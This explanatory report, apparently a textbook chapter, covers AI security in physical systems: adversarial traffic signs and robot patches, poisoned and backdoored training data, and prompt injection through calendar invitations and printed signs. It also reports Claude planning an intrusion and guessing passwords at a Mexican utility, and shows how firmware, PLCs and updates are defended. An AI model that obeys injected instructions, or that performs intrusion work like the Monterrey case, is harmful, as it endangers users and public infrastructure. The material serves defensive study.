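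*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving, but it did not establish how many cars were vulnerable. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from leading brands. They reproduced three published methods of hiding a sign with stickers, used each method to design patterns on two substitute recognition models, and applied the patterns to stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. Not every car recognised both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern. The researchers tested each combination three times on the roof of a car park, driving at 5 mph from about 50 metres away. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign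 when the driver needed it.

The laboratory scores were a poor guide both to the overall risk and to which attack would work on the cars. In the original papers, the patterns succeeded an average of 51.6% of the time when moved from one research model to another. On the cars, the overall success rate was 6.67%. Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two succeeded every time, both with stop signs on the same car. One of those two used a method that had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, while the method with the highest original rate, 89.8%, failed on every car.

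Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is an important reason. Three of the cars kept a sign in memory for at least 60 seconds after detecting it for one second, and cleared it only after driving past the sign's location. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed every time the car could recognise it. Suppose the car has six independent chances to recognise the sign as it approaches, and a sticker hides the sign 80% of the time at each one. The sticker then hides the sign for the whole approach only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of the time. Getting a fake sign into memory is much easier because one success is enough. A fake that is recognised 20% of the time at each chance gets into memory 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%, of the time.

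For one published method used on research models, the researchers calculated success rates of 12.4% for hiding a sign and 64.2% for making the system detect a sign that wasn't there. They didn't try fake signs on the cars, so the 6.67% figure doesn't cover that kind of attack. Memory can't fully explain the cars' resistance, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the one vulnerable car had it. The tests measured what the dashboard displayed, not whether a car braked. The researchers informed the manufacturers but report no fixes.

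Robots offer an attacker more than a sign to work with. At each step t, the vision-language-action models mentioned earlier compute

a(t) = f(x(t), l)

Here x is the camera image, l is the written instruction and a is the robot's movement. Each movement changes the next camera image, so one early mistake can lead to many others.

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can place one printed patch in the robot's view but can't alter its model, instruction or controller. The attacker watches only the first 40 steps of a task that may last for hundreds. The method places the patch on the part of the image that the model weights most heavily when processing the instruction. It then adjusts the patch's pattern to draw the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction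 and to bend the arm's path sharply.

With the patch, the OpenVLA model failed in 72% to 90% of attempts in simulation, depending on the type of task. With three earlier attack methods, given the same 40 steps to work from, it failed in 46% to 62%. The patch also markedly reduced the success rate of real robots. The attacker needs information from inside the model, which anyone can get for OpenVLA because its weights are public. This information is harder to get for a company's private model.

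*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a textured ball, 3 cm across, that disrupted robots' work in simulation and in the real world. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a natural-looking patch meant to steer a robot towards a movement the attacker has chosen whenever the patch is in view. One version requires no inside information, only the ability to send the model images and instructions and see which movements it predicts. Steering a robot is more worrying than making it fail at a task such as picking up a cup, because an attacker could make its arm hit someone.

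### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker controls some of the examples a model learns from. The training process works properly but fits the model to false data, so the machine later acts on patterns the attacker introduced.

Suppose the tank's demand model keeps a separate average for 7 a.m. on public holidays, calculated from 16 records in two years of hourly data. The true demand in all 16 is 0.05 cubic metres a second. An attacker with access to the archive changes 12 of them to 0.10. The average becomes

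(4 × 0.05 + 12 × 0.10) / 16 = 0.0875,

which is 75% too high. Only 12 of the 17,520 records are false, and the forecasts for ordinary days are as good as ever, so a general accuracy test would reveal almost nothing. On the next public holiday, the model might propose filling the tank to 3.8 m. If an operator agrees, the pump will run until the float switch stops it at 3.6 m.

Vassilev and colleagues call this targeted poisoning, because it affects a few chosen cases. Availability poisoning instead makes a model generally less accurate, which its owner is more likely to notice. Backdoor poisoning trains the model to respond to a trigger. For example, an attacker could add training records in which an outdoor temperature of exactly 11.11 °C always comes before very high demand, then later send that temperature through the weather feed. This lets the attacker choose when the attack takes effect,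 but requires access to both the training data and the later inputs.

An attacker can sometimes corrupt the archive without direct access to it. In the slow-drift attack on the level sensor, the plant's own software would store the false readings, and the next round of training might use them. Staff who clean up after a sensor attack therefore also need to remove the affected readings from the training data.

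Many developers start from a model trained by someone else on data from the internet, which increases the number of people who could have tampered with it. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a lapsed address and change what it serves. A publisher can guard against this by issuing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The hash exposes later tampering, but not data that was already false when the publisher calculated it. Backdoors can also be hard to remove. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors persisted through both further training for a new use and extra safety training.

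Poisoning training data is usually harder than fooling a trained model with a sticker. The attacker has to act before training, often without knowing which records the developer will use, and may wait months for the result. Poisoning therefore suits someone with long-standing access, such as a supplier or an employee, better than a passer-by.

### Instructions hidden in text and images

A conventional controller keeps its program separate from its data. A level reading of 2.5 m may cause the tank's PLC to leave the pump running, but no reading can change its program. A language model, by contrast, receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents in a single stream, and relies only on learned patterns to determine which parts to follow. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in the input. The attack is indirect if the attacker hides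 the instructions in material that another person's assistant will read.

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used calendar invitations to operate equipment in a home. Their target was Google's Gemini assistant, which passes work to smaller agents for tasks such as reading a calendar or controlling appliances. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent the victim an invitation with instructions in its title. This required only the victim's email address.
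2. The victim asked Gemini about upcoming events, and the calendar agent returned the title along with the rest.
3. The title entered the main model's working text, where it set an action to perform later.
4. When the victim thanked the assistant, the main model called the home agent, which opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights.

As a precaution, Google had already allowed only the main model to start other agents and kept each agent's working text private. But the main model had to see the agents' answers to be useful, and the instructions reached it in one of those answers.

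Using only their own accounts and homes, the researchers demonstrated 14 harmful outcomes, most of them digital, and rated 10 as high risk or worse. They rated opening the windows as critical because someone could then photograph the user at home, and rated the danger of a burglar climbing in one step lower, as severe. They estimated that a full set of defences would lower the overall risk from the windows to medium, and the risk from the boiler and lights from high to low. These ratings are judgements about effort and harm, and the estimate for the defences is not an experimental result. The study gives no success rate over repeated attempts.

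The researchers reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google then required users to confirm sensitive actions, including control of devices, and improved its filters for hidden instructions and suspicious links. It said that internal tests had validated the changes and that all users had them before the findings became public. The confirmation step is the easiest of these fixes to trust because it still works if a filter misses the hidden text, but it depends on people reading the question before they tap "yes".

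Attackers can also put malicious instructions on a printed sign. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) studied drones and vehicles that use a vision-language model to decide what to do. It assumes an attacker who knows the machine's task and its model's standing instructions, and who can put up a sign but can't break into the machine. A search program tries different wordings and colours on a set of images until it finds a sign that works across many of them.

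| Test with OpenAI's GPT-4o | What the sign was meant to cause | Rate without sign | Rate with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof for an emergency landing, from still images | The drone picks a roof with people on it | 0% | 73% |
| Finding a police car from the air, from still images | The drone picks a civilian car | 0% | 92% |
| Flying and landing in a simulator | The drone lands on a roof covered in debris | 0% | 92% |
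| Small robot car with an obstacle ahead, sign on the obstacle | The car drives on | 4% | 88% |
| The same robot car, sign beside its path | The car drives on | 4% | 93% |

The robot car's model often identified the danger. One of its explanations noted that the car could hit something if it moved forward, but then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The researchers scored the model's commands for pictures from the car's camera, so the last two rows count bad commands, not collisions.

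The wording of the signs mattered more than their design. In the still-image landing test, plain black-and-white signs with well-chosen words succeeded 25.5% of the time, compared with about 6% for signs with poorly chosen words in the best colours. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked, which would make an attack less obvious to many passers-by.

GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5, which the team also tested, both date from 2024, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. Newer models may not be safer, though. The signs worked less well on InternVL2.5, with success rates of 54% and 42% in the two robot-car tests, and Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's greater vulnerability to its better reading ability. A model that reads signs more reliably will also read hostile ones more reliably, unless it has been trained to recognize which ones to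 ignore.

Making machines ignore all signs isn't a good remedy, because a driverless car needs to respond to a road worker with a hand-held sign. A household robot could accept commands only from members of the household, but nobody can list in advance everyone who will have a good reason to direct a car. Burbano and colleagues conclude that the machine has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its situation and task. This describes the problem fairly but doesn't yet provide a method for solving it.

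### When every check passes

An audit of messages, permissions and uptime would have found nothing wrong during the calendar attack. Google delivered the invitation exactly as its sender had written it, the assistant had the user's permission to open the windows, and every service was running.

The same could happen at the tank. Suppose a language-model office assistant reads the utility's email and prepares proposals for the operator. It receives what looks like a hydrant-testing notice, with an instruction to have the tank at 3.9 m by noon. The assistant passes this on, a properly logged-in operator approves it, and the PLC receives an authentic command. Nobody has stolen or altered a record or blocked anything.

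One response is to extend the definition of integrity to cover meaning and context. NIST's taxonomy of AI attacks already does this by treating a model's bad behaviour as an integrity violation. This is practical because organisations already have staff and procedures for integrity breaches. But they cannot verify that a machine has understood a message properly the way they can use a signature or hash to verify that the message is unchanged. The broader definition also applies only when there is an attacker. If the assistant had misread a genuine notice and proposed the same 3.9 m, the taxonomy would not count the error as an integrity violation, even though the water would rise to the same level.

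A narrower version of this reply is more convincing. The sender of the email had authority to send email but not to set the tank's level, so the assistant let an unauthorised person issue a command. On this view, prompt injection is an ordinary breach of integrity, and the remedy is to track where each instruction came from. This view works less well for other attacks. A patch beside a robot gives no instruction, and anyone is allowed to put an object on a pavement. The view also has difficulty in the street, where strangers sometimes do have the authority to direct a car.

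Another reply is to add goals. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham et al., 2026) explains that NIST's framework for cyber-physical systems uses the broader idea of "trustworthiness", which combines security and privacy with safety, reliability and resilience. Another possible goal is controllability, meaning that the right people can always stop or redirect the machine. This goal is attractive because staff can test it by pressing the stop button. But adding goals doesn't resolve conflicts between them. For example, stopping a pump may be safe for the street but dangerous for the town. Safety also depends on the whole machine and its surroundings, so a security team can't guarantee it by protecting information.

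The third option is to keep the three goals as they are and treat everything else as safety. This is close to how CISA and its partners use the terms, and it draws on a profession that already designs for harm from any cause. Its weakness is that safety engineers often estimate risk from failure rates in normal use, which are a poor guide to faults that someone can cause deliberately. If a vision model misses one stop sign in 10,000 at random, an engineer may accept the risk because other protections will catch most of the errors. But an attacker can put a sticker on the sign at the busiest junction in town, and the same model may then miss that sign every time.

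The third reply is the most useful for designing a machine, provided that the safety analysis includes an adversary who picks the worst moment. It leads directly to protections that work whether a bad command came from an attacker, a software error or a tired operator. Investigators still need the narrow sense of integrity to find out which of these was the source. The agencies' guidance recommends that logs record an AI system's actions under its own identity, separate from those of staff and ordinary machines. At the tank, investigators could then see from the log that the figure of 3.9 m came from the assistant, even though the operator approved it.

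### Limits that do not trust the model

Trying to detect every bad input is an unreliable defence and sometimes too slow. Hatami and colleagues give the example of a test that identifies fake recordings by comparing them with the faint hum of the electricity grid. The test needs 15 to 20 seconds of signal, while a protective relay may work on a 4-millisecond cycle. They argue that the actions of a safety-critical machine should not depend on detection alone.

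An alternative is to limit the machine's actions through run-time assurance. A controller much simpler than the AI model checks each command the model proposes, and substitutes a safe one if the command would take the machine outside safe bounds. Engineers can test the controller exhaustively if it is as simple as a rule with four comparisons, whereas they cannot test a large neural network on every possible input.

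CISA and its partners warn against letting language models make safety decisions because AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information. They advise caution wherever AI directly influences control, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. If AI changes control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, other sensors or extra points where a person can step in.

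The tank's PLC could accept a switch-on level for the pump only between 1.5 m and 2.0 m, and a switch-off level only between 2.8 m and 3.3 m. It would ignore any proposed level outside these ranges and keep its current settings.

| Proposed levels (on / off) | Possible reason | PLC's response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m / 3.3 m | The model expects a busy morning | Accepts | The tank can store 15 cubic metres more |
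| 2.0 m / 5.0 m | Poisoned data or an honest error | Refuses | The pump still stops at 3.0 m |
| 2.95 m / 3.0 m | An attempt to wear out the pump | Refuses | The pump avoids switching every 50 seconds |
| 1.5 m / 2.8 m | A hidden instruction, timed for a power cut | Accepts | The tank may hold 25 cubic metres less when the pump loses power |

If the model controlled the pump directly, the override would have to act before the level reached a limit. Suppose it checks the level once a minute and the pump takes up to another minute to stop. With nobody drawing water, a running pump raises the level by 12 cm a minute. To stay below the float switch at 3.6 m, the override must therefore stop the pump at

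3.6 − 2 × 0.12 = 3.36 m.

This limit depends only on the pump, the tank and the timing, so it stays the same even if the AI model is wrong, poisoned or under an attacker's influence.

The matching rule for low levels is weaker. If demand can reach 0.10 cubic metres a second, the level falls by 12 cm a minute with the pump off, so the override must start the pump before the level drops below 0.74 m to keep it from falling past the low limit of 0.5 m. At that demand, the pump can only just keep up. If a burst main pushes demand higher, the level keeps falling even with the pump running, and no command can prevent this because the pump lacks the capacity.

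The last proposal in the table also shows that a command within the limits can still do harm, because the rule doesn't account for the power cut. If the pump stops with the water at 1.5 m instead of 2.0 m, the town has 16 minutes 40 seconds before the level reaches the low limit, instead of 25 minutes. Tighter limits would reduce this loss of time, but they would also restrict how useful the model can be. The operator can at least calculate the worst case beforehand.

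Mobile machines are harder to protect because simple rules often can't describe what is safe. A distance sensor that stops the small robot car when something is half a metre ahead would defeat the attack that uses a sign to make it proceed. No equally simple rule protects the drone, because both roofs are flat and within reach. Recognising people on one of them probably requires another learned vision model, which may have weaknesses of its own. A distance sensor may not help a car that misses a stop sign either, since the road ahead may be clear until another vehicle arrives from the side. Even an emergency stop that works correctly can be abused, since someone who learns what triggers it can use it to block a street.

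Human approval, like other limits, can fail to stop commands that look reasonable. The operator who approved 3.9 m had seen a convincing notice. Hatami and colleagues warn that attackers could use faked voices or images to persuade staff to authorise something dangerous. A fixed rule cannot be persuaded, which is a reason to keep one beneath the human check. It is also a reason for caution about the agencies' suggestion that software thresholds can move from fixed settings towards anomaly detection as operators gain experience. If the anomaly detector is a learned model, it has some of the same weaknesses it is meant to protect against.

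The override also needs an accurate measurement. If the level sensor reads a metre too low, the rule will let the pump run past 3.36 m, and only the float switch will stop it. The limits must also be protected from changes by an attacker. Someone who can both send proposals and edit the PLC's settings could raise the permitted maximum from 3.3 m to 5.0 m and then send a proposal that passes every check.

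## The platform: controllers, firmware, updates and remote access

An attacker who takes over the tank's PLC can delete its limits on the pump, and then the quality of the AI model's proposals no longer matters. The same problem arises throughout the platform, from the chips to the service that delivers new software.

### The layers around the model

A model is a program, so it needs an operating system to run. Firmware runs on the machine's chips and loads the operating system at startup. Software generally has to rely on what the layer below it reports. If altered firmware reports a false version number, a security program may be unable to detect it.

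The tank has two of these stacks, one in the computer that runs the demand model and another in the PLC.

| Layer | At the water tank | What an attacker who controls it can do to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Processors, memory chips and the sensor's electronics | Read the model's weights or cause errors in its calculations |
| Firmware | The built-in software that starts each machine | Load an altered operating system at every start |
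| Operating software | The operating system on the model's computer | Replace the model, change its inputs or stop it |
| Controller logic | The PLC's rules for switching the pump | Ignore the model's proposals |
| Local links | Cables between the sensor, the PLC and the model's computer | Alter or block readings and proposals on the way |
| Vendor remote access | The vendor's connection to the site | Do anything the vendor's staff can do, such as retrain the model |
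| Update service | The server that supplies new software and models | Install a model of the attacker's choice at every site |

An attacker in the firmware is often harder to remove than one in the operating system, because reinstalling the operating system does not change the firmware.

A sound model can't compensate for any of this. Let x be the true conditions at the tank and f the model, so that on an intact platform the pump's upper switching level is f(x). On a compromised platform it is

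h(f(g(x))),

where g is what the attacker does to the model's inputs and h is what the attacker does to its output. If h turns every proposal into 5.0 m, the setting is 5.0 m for every possible f. A model that resists stickers and poisoned data then protects the street no better than a poor one. An attacker who controls only g has less power, because false inputs still have to lead the model to the wrong answer.

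Testing the model wouldn't reveal the attack on its output, since the model is unchanged and still outputs 3.0 m. The anomaly detector may not help either, because the attacker can switch it off if it runs on the same PLC.

Abbasi and Cardenas reviewed 17 years of research on attacks and defences for PLCs, and describe these controllers as prime targets because they connect computers to the physical world. PLCs are hard to secure partly because they have to be convenient for engineers. *How Are Industrial Control Systems Insecure by Design?* (Ayub, Jo and colleagues, 2023) traces weaknesses in real PLCs to the design features that make them useful for controlling a process. For example, if an engineer can load a new program over the network while a plant is running, an intruder may be able to do it too.

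Checking the PLC's program does not always reveal an attack. The program, or control logic, is the set of rules that engineers write, such as "stop the pump at 3.0 m", and a separate piece of software, the logic engine, carries them out. Most published attacks change the logic, but Qasim, Ayub and colleagues attacked the engine instead in *Attacking the IEC-61131 Logic Engine in Programmable Logic Controllers*. If an attacker disabled the tank's logic engine, an inspector would find the 3.0 m rule exactly as the engineers had written it, but the PLC would no longer apply it.

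### One weakness in many machines

A maker that sells thousands of identical machines may also sell thousands of copies of one mistake. Suppose a utility has 50 stations like the tank, and at each one there is a 1% chance a year that a thief extracts the secret key that authorises changes to the PLC. If every station has its own key, the utility can expect about one theft every two years, and each theft exposes one station. If all 50 stations share a key, the chance that a thief gets it from at least one of them is

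1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5% a year,

and the thief can then use it at all 50. The average number of stations exposed each year rises from 0.5 to almost 20. They also become exposed together, so the utility can't count on sending staff from unaffected stations to run the others by hand.

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw, called UniPwn, in robots made by Unitree. IEEE Spectrum reported that the flaw was in the Bluetooth service owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi. The robots all used the same built-in encryption keys, and the service did not properly check the text it received, so someone nearby could take complete control. The flaw affected two four-legged robots, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. Makris and Finisterre warned that a compromised robot could take over others within Bluetooth range without human help, but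 they did not report that this had happened.

They had first contacted Unitree in May and went public after the company stopped replying. Unitree then issued its statement about fixes and promised to send them to its robots. Giving each robot its own key would have prevented one stolen key from giving access to all of them, but every robot would still have contained the same faulty code.

Machines that look unrelated can also share a weakness. The security company Forescout describes a flaw in a ready-made networking component that affects several products, including some industrial controllers. A plant that buys from two manufacturers to avoid depending on either one may therefore have the same flaw in both sets of machines.

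An AI model is another shared component. If a sticker defeats the model in one delivery robot, it will probably defeat the same model in the others. The maker can correct all of them overnight through the update service, but it can also install a bad model just as quickly. A cautious vendor might update one of the 50 stations, wait a week, update five more and then do the rest. This would catch an update that causes trouble immediately, but an attacker could get past it with one that behaves normally for a month.

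### From the office network to the plant: Monterrey

Most plants have some connection to an office network, because managers want production figures and AI models need data. An intruder on the office network can search for that connection. In January 2026, an intruder at the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area of Mexico used AI models for much of this search.

The utility was one of several Mexican government organisations that an unknown attacker broke into between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security, a security company, recovered a large collection of material from the campaign and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to help analyse the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of the recovered items, mostly AI-written malicious scripts.

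The attacker used commercial AI models. Anthropic's Claude helped plan the intrusion and wrote, tested and corrected the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models processed the collected data and organised the results in Spanish. The main tool Claude wrote reached 17,000 lines, with 49 modules built on publicly known techniques. A separate program for controlling compromised computers went from a basic version to a professional one within two days.

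Once the attacker was inside the office network, Claude searched it and found a server that connected the office to systems for monitoring and controlling industrial equipment. According to Dragos, the attacker had not been looking for such equipment and showed no meaningful knowledge of it. But Claude identified the server as a valuable target and a possible route into the plant. Claude noted that the login page required only a password, studied the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had got into the plant's control systems.

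The AI made the plant visible to an attacker who hadn't been looking for one and cut days or weeks of tool-building to hours, but Dragos concluded that it brought no new industrial techniques. Dragos also says it has not seen attackers in real cases use AI that can compromise and disrupt infrastructure by itself.

The attacker's files are unusually direct evidence of what the models did, but weaker evidence of how much time the models saved, because nobody carried out the same intrusion without AI for comparison. The case supports Dragos's advice that plants need monitoring as well as barriers, since one good password seems to have kept the attacker out of the gateway. Dragos also has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells a monitoring platform.

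Attackers on industrial plants often don't need new techniques, so the absence of new ones is only mildly reassuring. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes attacks since at least March 2026 on programmable logic controllers in US government facilities, water systems and the energy sector. US agencies believe the group responsible has links to Iran. The group used the manufacturer's own configuration software on controllers it could reach, without exploiting any software flaw.

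Such simple methods can have serious effects. Cybersecurity Dive reported that suspected Iran-linked attackers targeted drinking water and wastewater utilities in 12 US states in the summer of 2026. The attackers changed passwords and temporarily left operators unable to monitor their systems. Some utilities had to suspend water service briefly or deal with sewage floods.

At the invented tank, an intruder in the office network would probably look for the computer that runs the demand model, because it receives weather forecasts from the office side and sends proposals towards the PLC.

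### Reading first and writing later: the Siemens advisory

An attacker who reaches a controller may at first do little except read from it. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, an August 2026 advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, describes this pattern. The attackers use internet scanning services to find Siemens controllers that are reachable from outside and run outdated software or are poorly protected. With AI assistance, they turn public information and freely available software into scripts that look like ordinary monitoring tools but can read and change a controller's memory, settings and control logic. The targets include controllers built for safety functions.

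The agencies judge that the activity is probably long-term reconnaissance. The attackers learn how each plant works by reading from its controllers, which prepares them to disrupt the process later by writing to them. The agencies also report that the attackers have already done some writing to the controllers' memory, possibly to test what the scripts can do.

A controller's memory may contain hundreds of unlabeled numbers, and reading them over time can help an attacker work out what they mean. At the tank, an hour of readings would show that one number rises and falls with the water while another stays at 3.0. The water behaves normally throughout, so no alarm based on the residual will sound. Network monitoring is more likely to detect the attacker. The agencies suggest looking for connections from computers that engineers don't use to program controllers, activity outside working hours,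 and settings changes without a matching work order.

The advisory does not attribute the activity to a group or government, and it identifies no victims. It does not specify which AI models produced the scripts or how the agencies recognised them as AI-generated. The agencies write that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required", but give no measurements. They list possible consequences, such as damaged equipment and safety incidents, but do not report that any have happened. Connecting this activity to the Iran-linked group would be speculation, even though that group was also interested in PLCs in the same year.

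### Tests in industrial laboratories

In September and October 2026, three security companies each reported tests that give a better idea of what AI can do to industrial equipment. All three stand to gain if plant owners worry more about AI.

Forescout gave Claude a working attack on one PLC model, and Claude adapted it to a similar model with a researcher's help. The final stage took 8 hours 32 minutes of work, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in AI fees. The researcher had to steer Claude away from dead ends and supply technical details it could not work out. Once the attack worked, Claude produced two useful versions of it in 12 minutes. An attempt to develop it further then wrote to the wrong part of the PLC's memory and destroyed the device.

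Forescout accepts that the same researcher could arguably have done the job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without destroying the PLC. The test also covered only one flaw and one new device, and the versions of Claude it used were no longer the strongest models available. But the destroyed PLC illustrates that even a clumsy attack can stop a plant. Forescout thinks the more immediate risk comes from AI agents that have permission to work on physical equipment and do the wrong thing.

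The consultancy Booz Allen reported much faster results from tests in its isolated OT laboratory (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*). AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. The agents worked on unfamiliar industrial systems, worked around obstacles, and moved physical equipment. They got from a compromised outer defence to the control network in just over 16 minutes. The tank takes about that long to fill from 2.0 m to 3.0 m, so an operator warned at the start might not reach the site in time.

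The 16 minutes exclude the time needed to break through the outer defence. Eight successes are also a small sample. Even if the scenarios were a random selection of real plants, which they were not, eight out of eight would be compatible with a true success rate of about 69%. Booz Allen also has an interest in the result. Its *OT Cybersecurity for Business* advertises security assessments and laboratories that replicate real industrial equipment. In September, after testing 18 models, Booz Allen (2026) announced that a leading model could carry out a whole network intrusion without human guidance, and it launched a product against AI attackers in the same press release.

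*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company Frenos tested how well ten AI models could plan attacks, not carry them out. Frenos gave the models information about industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. The nearly 17,000 tests included 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90% of their attempts, while three that the researchers considered frontier models succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded 36.2% of the time and the best American one 5.2%.

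If Frenos divided the attempts evenly, each model had 252, so luck can't explain gaps of this size. But Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or find out what the successful ones had in common. A plan that looks complete may also fail on real equipment. However, Frenos guided the models with a fairly simple setup, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said a better one could have improved their results. Frenos sells simulated attacks on industrial systems, according to CIO Influence's *Frenos Launches Industry's First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*.

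The Forescout and Booz Allen results probably differ more because of the tasks than because of the models. Forescout's task required new machine code for a small device whose inner workings the AI could barely observe, and each mistake could crash the device. An agent moving through a network can use well-documented methods and usually sees at once whether a step has worked. The difficulty of compromising a controller's internals therefore still gives defenders some protection, but not against attackers who don't need to do so, such as the group that used the manufacturer's configuration software.

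### Secure start-up and signed updates

Secure start-up begins with a small program that the maker builds permanently into the chip. This program uses a public key to check the maker's digital signature on the firmware. If the signature is valid, the firmware runs and checks the operating system in the same way, and these checks can continue up to the AI model's weights. An attacker who alters a file can't produce a valid signature for it without the maker's private key.

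The checks run only when the machine starts. Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025) point out in *CyFence* that such checks don't stop an attacker who exploits a memory flaw in genuine software while it is running. The tank's PLC might run for two years between restarts. A restart would clear malicious code that existed only in memory, but the flaw that let it in would remain.

An attacker can also try to install an old version of the firmware that has a genuine signature and a known flaw. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026), a survey of hardware-based security, describes a start-up system that blocks this. One way to block it is for the device to store its latest version number and reject anything lower. However, the tank's operator then couldn't return to the old version if the new one made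 the pump malfunction.

With signed updates, a device checks the maker's signature before it installs anything. This blocks forged updates from an impostor's server, but it doesn't stop an attacker who steals the private key or slips malicious code into software that the maker then signs. In either case, every machine in the fleet will accept the malicious update. A maker can reduce this risk by keeping the key on a device with no network connection and requiring two people to approve each signature.

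A valid signature also doesn't guarantee that an update suits a particular plant. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA advise owners to test updates in a development environment before installing them on working equipment.

### A protected check inside the controller

Longari and colleagues designed CyFence to detect a controller that an attacker has taken over. It uses a trusted execution environment, an area of the processor that the hardware keeps separate from ordinary software. CyFence receives the sensor readings there, checks the controller's behaviour and selects a response if something is wrong. The controller stays outside because moving it in would make the protected area larger and harder to verify, especially if the controller uses machine learning.

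The check relies on the fact that a well-designed control loop approaches its target at a predictable rate. At time t, the controlled quantity has to lie within

target ± e^(−ω_n ξ t),

where ω_n reflects how fast the loop responds and ξ how strongly it damps oscillations. The permitted band narrows as time passes. If ω_n ξ is 5 per second, the band extends 0.61 either side of the target after a tenth of a second, but only 0.08 after half a second. CyFence also reacts if the controller misses its deadline, which covers an attacker who simply stops it.

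The researchers tested CyFence on a simulated car with anti-lock brakes as it slowed from 35 to 5 metres a second. The brakes were set to keep wheel slip, a measure of how much the wheel skids, at 0.12, and the attacker changed this target. When CyFence detected the change, it switched to a second controller that the attacker had not touched.

| Target for wheel slip | Time to detection | Braking distance without CyFence | Braking distance with CyFence |
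|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (no attack) | – | 62.87 m | 62.87 m |
| 0.1 | 0.88 s | 63.63 m | 63.56 m |
| 0.5 | 0.29 s | 71.87 m | 64.20 m |
| 0.9 | 0.18 s | 90.68 m | 63.87 m |

CyFence detected the most dangerous attack fastest. The slowest detection was for an attack that added less than a metre to the braking distance.

The researchers measured the extra computing time separately, on a development board. The check added 27 microseconds per cycle when the program looked up the limits in a stored table and 502 microseconds when it calculated them. Anti-lock brakes typically complete a cycle every 5 milliseconds, so the check would use about 0.5% of the available time with the table and 10% without it. Longari and colleagues call both figures negligible, but 10% could be too much for a controller that is already busy.

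CyFence treats sensor data from the vehicle's network as genuine, so false readings could mislead it. Detection also takes longer for slow processes, because the permitted band narrows slowly. The recovery plan needs a spare controller that the attacker can't reach. For more complex machines, such as robots that work alongside people, Longari and colleagues suggest shutting down instead, which is safe only if the machine can stop without causing harm.

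The tank's PLC could use the same principle to protect the limits on its switching levels. The protected area would store the permitted range of 2.8 m to 3.3 m for stopping the pump, and only software in that area could operate the pump's switch. If ordinary software could also operate the switch, an attacker could use it to bypass the limits.

### An identity derived from the chip

Giving every machine its own key solves the shared-key problem, but a thief with physical access may still be able to extract a stored key. A physically unclonable function removes the need to store one. Chips of the same design differ slightly because manufacturing is never uniform. In SRAM, a common type of memory, these differences make each cell tend towards 0 or 1 when the power comes on, producing a pattern that can identify the chip.

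The fingerprint varies slightly between starts because temperature, voltage and ageing make some cells come up differently. If each of 128 cells has a 5% chance of doing so, about six will differ from the recorded pattern in a typical start, and all 128 will match only about once in 700 starts. A different chip would differ in about 64 cells, so a checker that tolerates up to 25 differences will almost never confuse the two chips. But as the chip ages, its pattern may drift beyond that limit, and the plant's network would then reject a genuine PLC.

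Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi also discuss tying AI models to particular hardware. The tank's vendor could encrypt the model's weights with a key that only the chip in the tank's computer can reproduce, after correcting for unstable cells. A copy of the encrypted file would be useless on another machine, but an intruder who controlled the tank's own computer could still read the weights from memory while the model was running.

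The fingerprint identifies only the chip. Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi point out that a device with authentic chips can still have other parts that someone has modified. A separate security chip, called a trusted platform module, can record hashes of the software as it loads and report them to a server. The server can then refuse to work with a PLC whose software has changed. Like secure start-up, this may miss code that an attacker adds to memory later.

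### Network separation and inventories

Network separation limits how far an intruder can get without breaking in again. For the Siemens controllers, the five agencies recommend blocking all access from the internet, placing a buffer network between the office and plant networks, and, where appropriate, using one-way gateways to export measurements. They also recommend requiring more than a password for remote access, which would make password guessing of the kind Claude tried in Monterrey far less likely to succeed.

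Every remaining connection is a possible route for an attacker. If the utility switches on the vendor's link to the tank for only two hours a month, the link is open less than 0.3% of the time, and an intruder who tries it at random will almost always find it closed. But an intruder inside the vendor's network can wait for the next maintenance session. SANS notes that suppliers and integrators often have trusted access to many plants, along with detailed documentation, so compromising one can give an attacker leverage over dozens of owners. The five agencies add that an owner may not realise that a contractor's remote access has left a PLC exposed.

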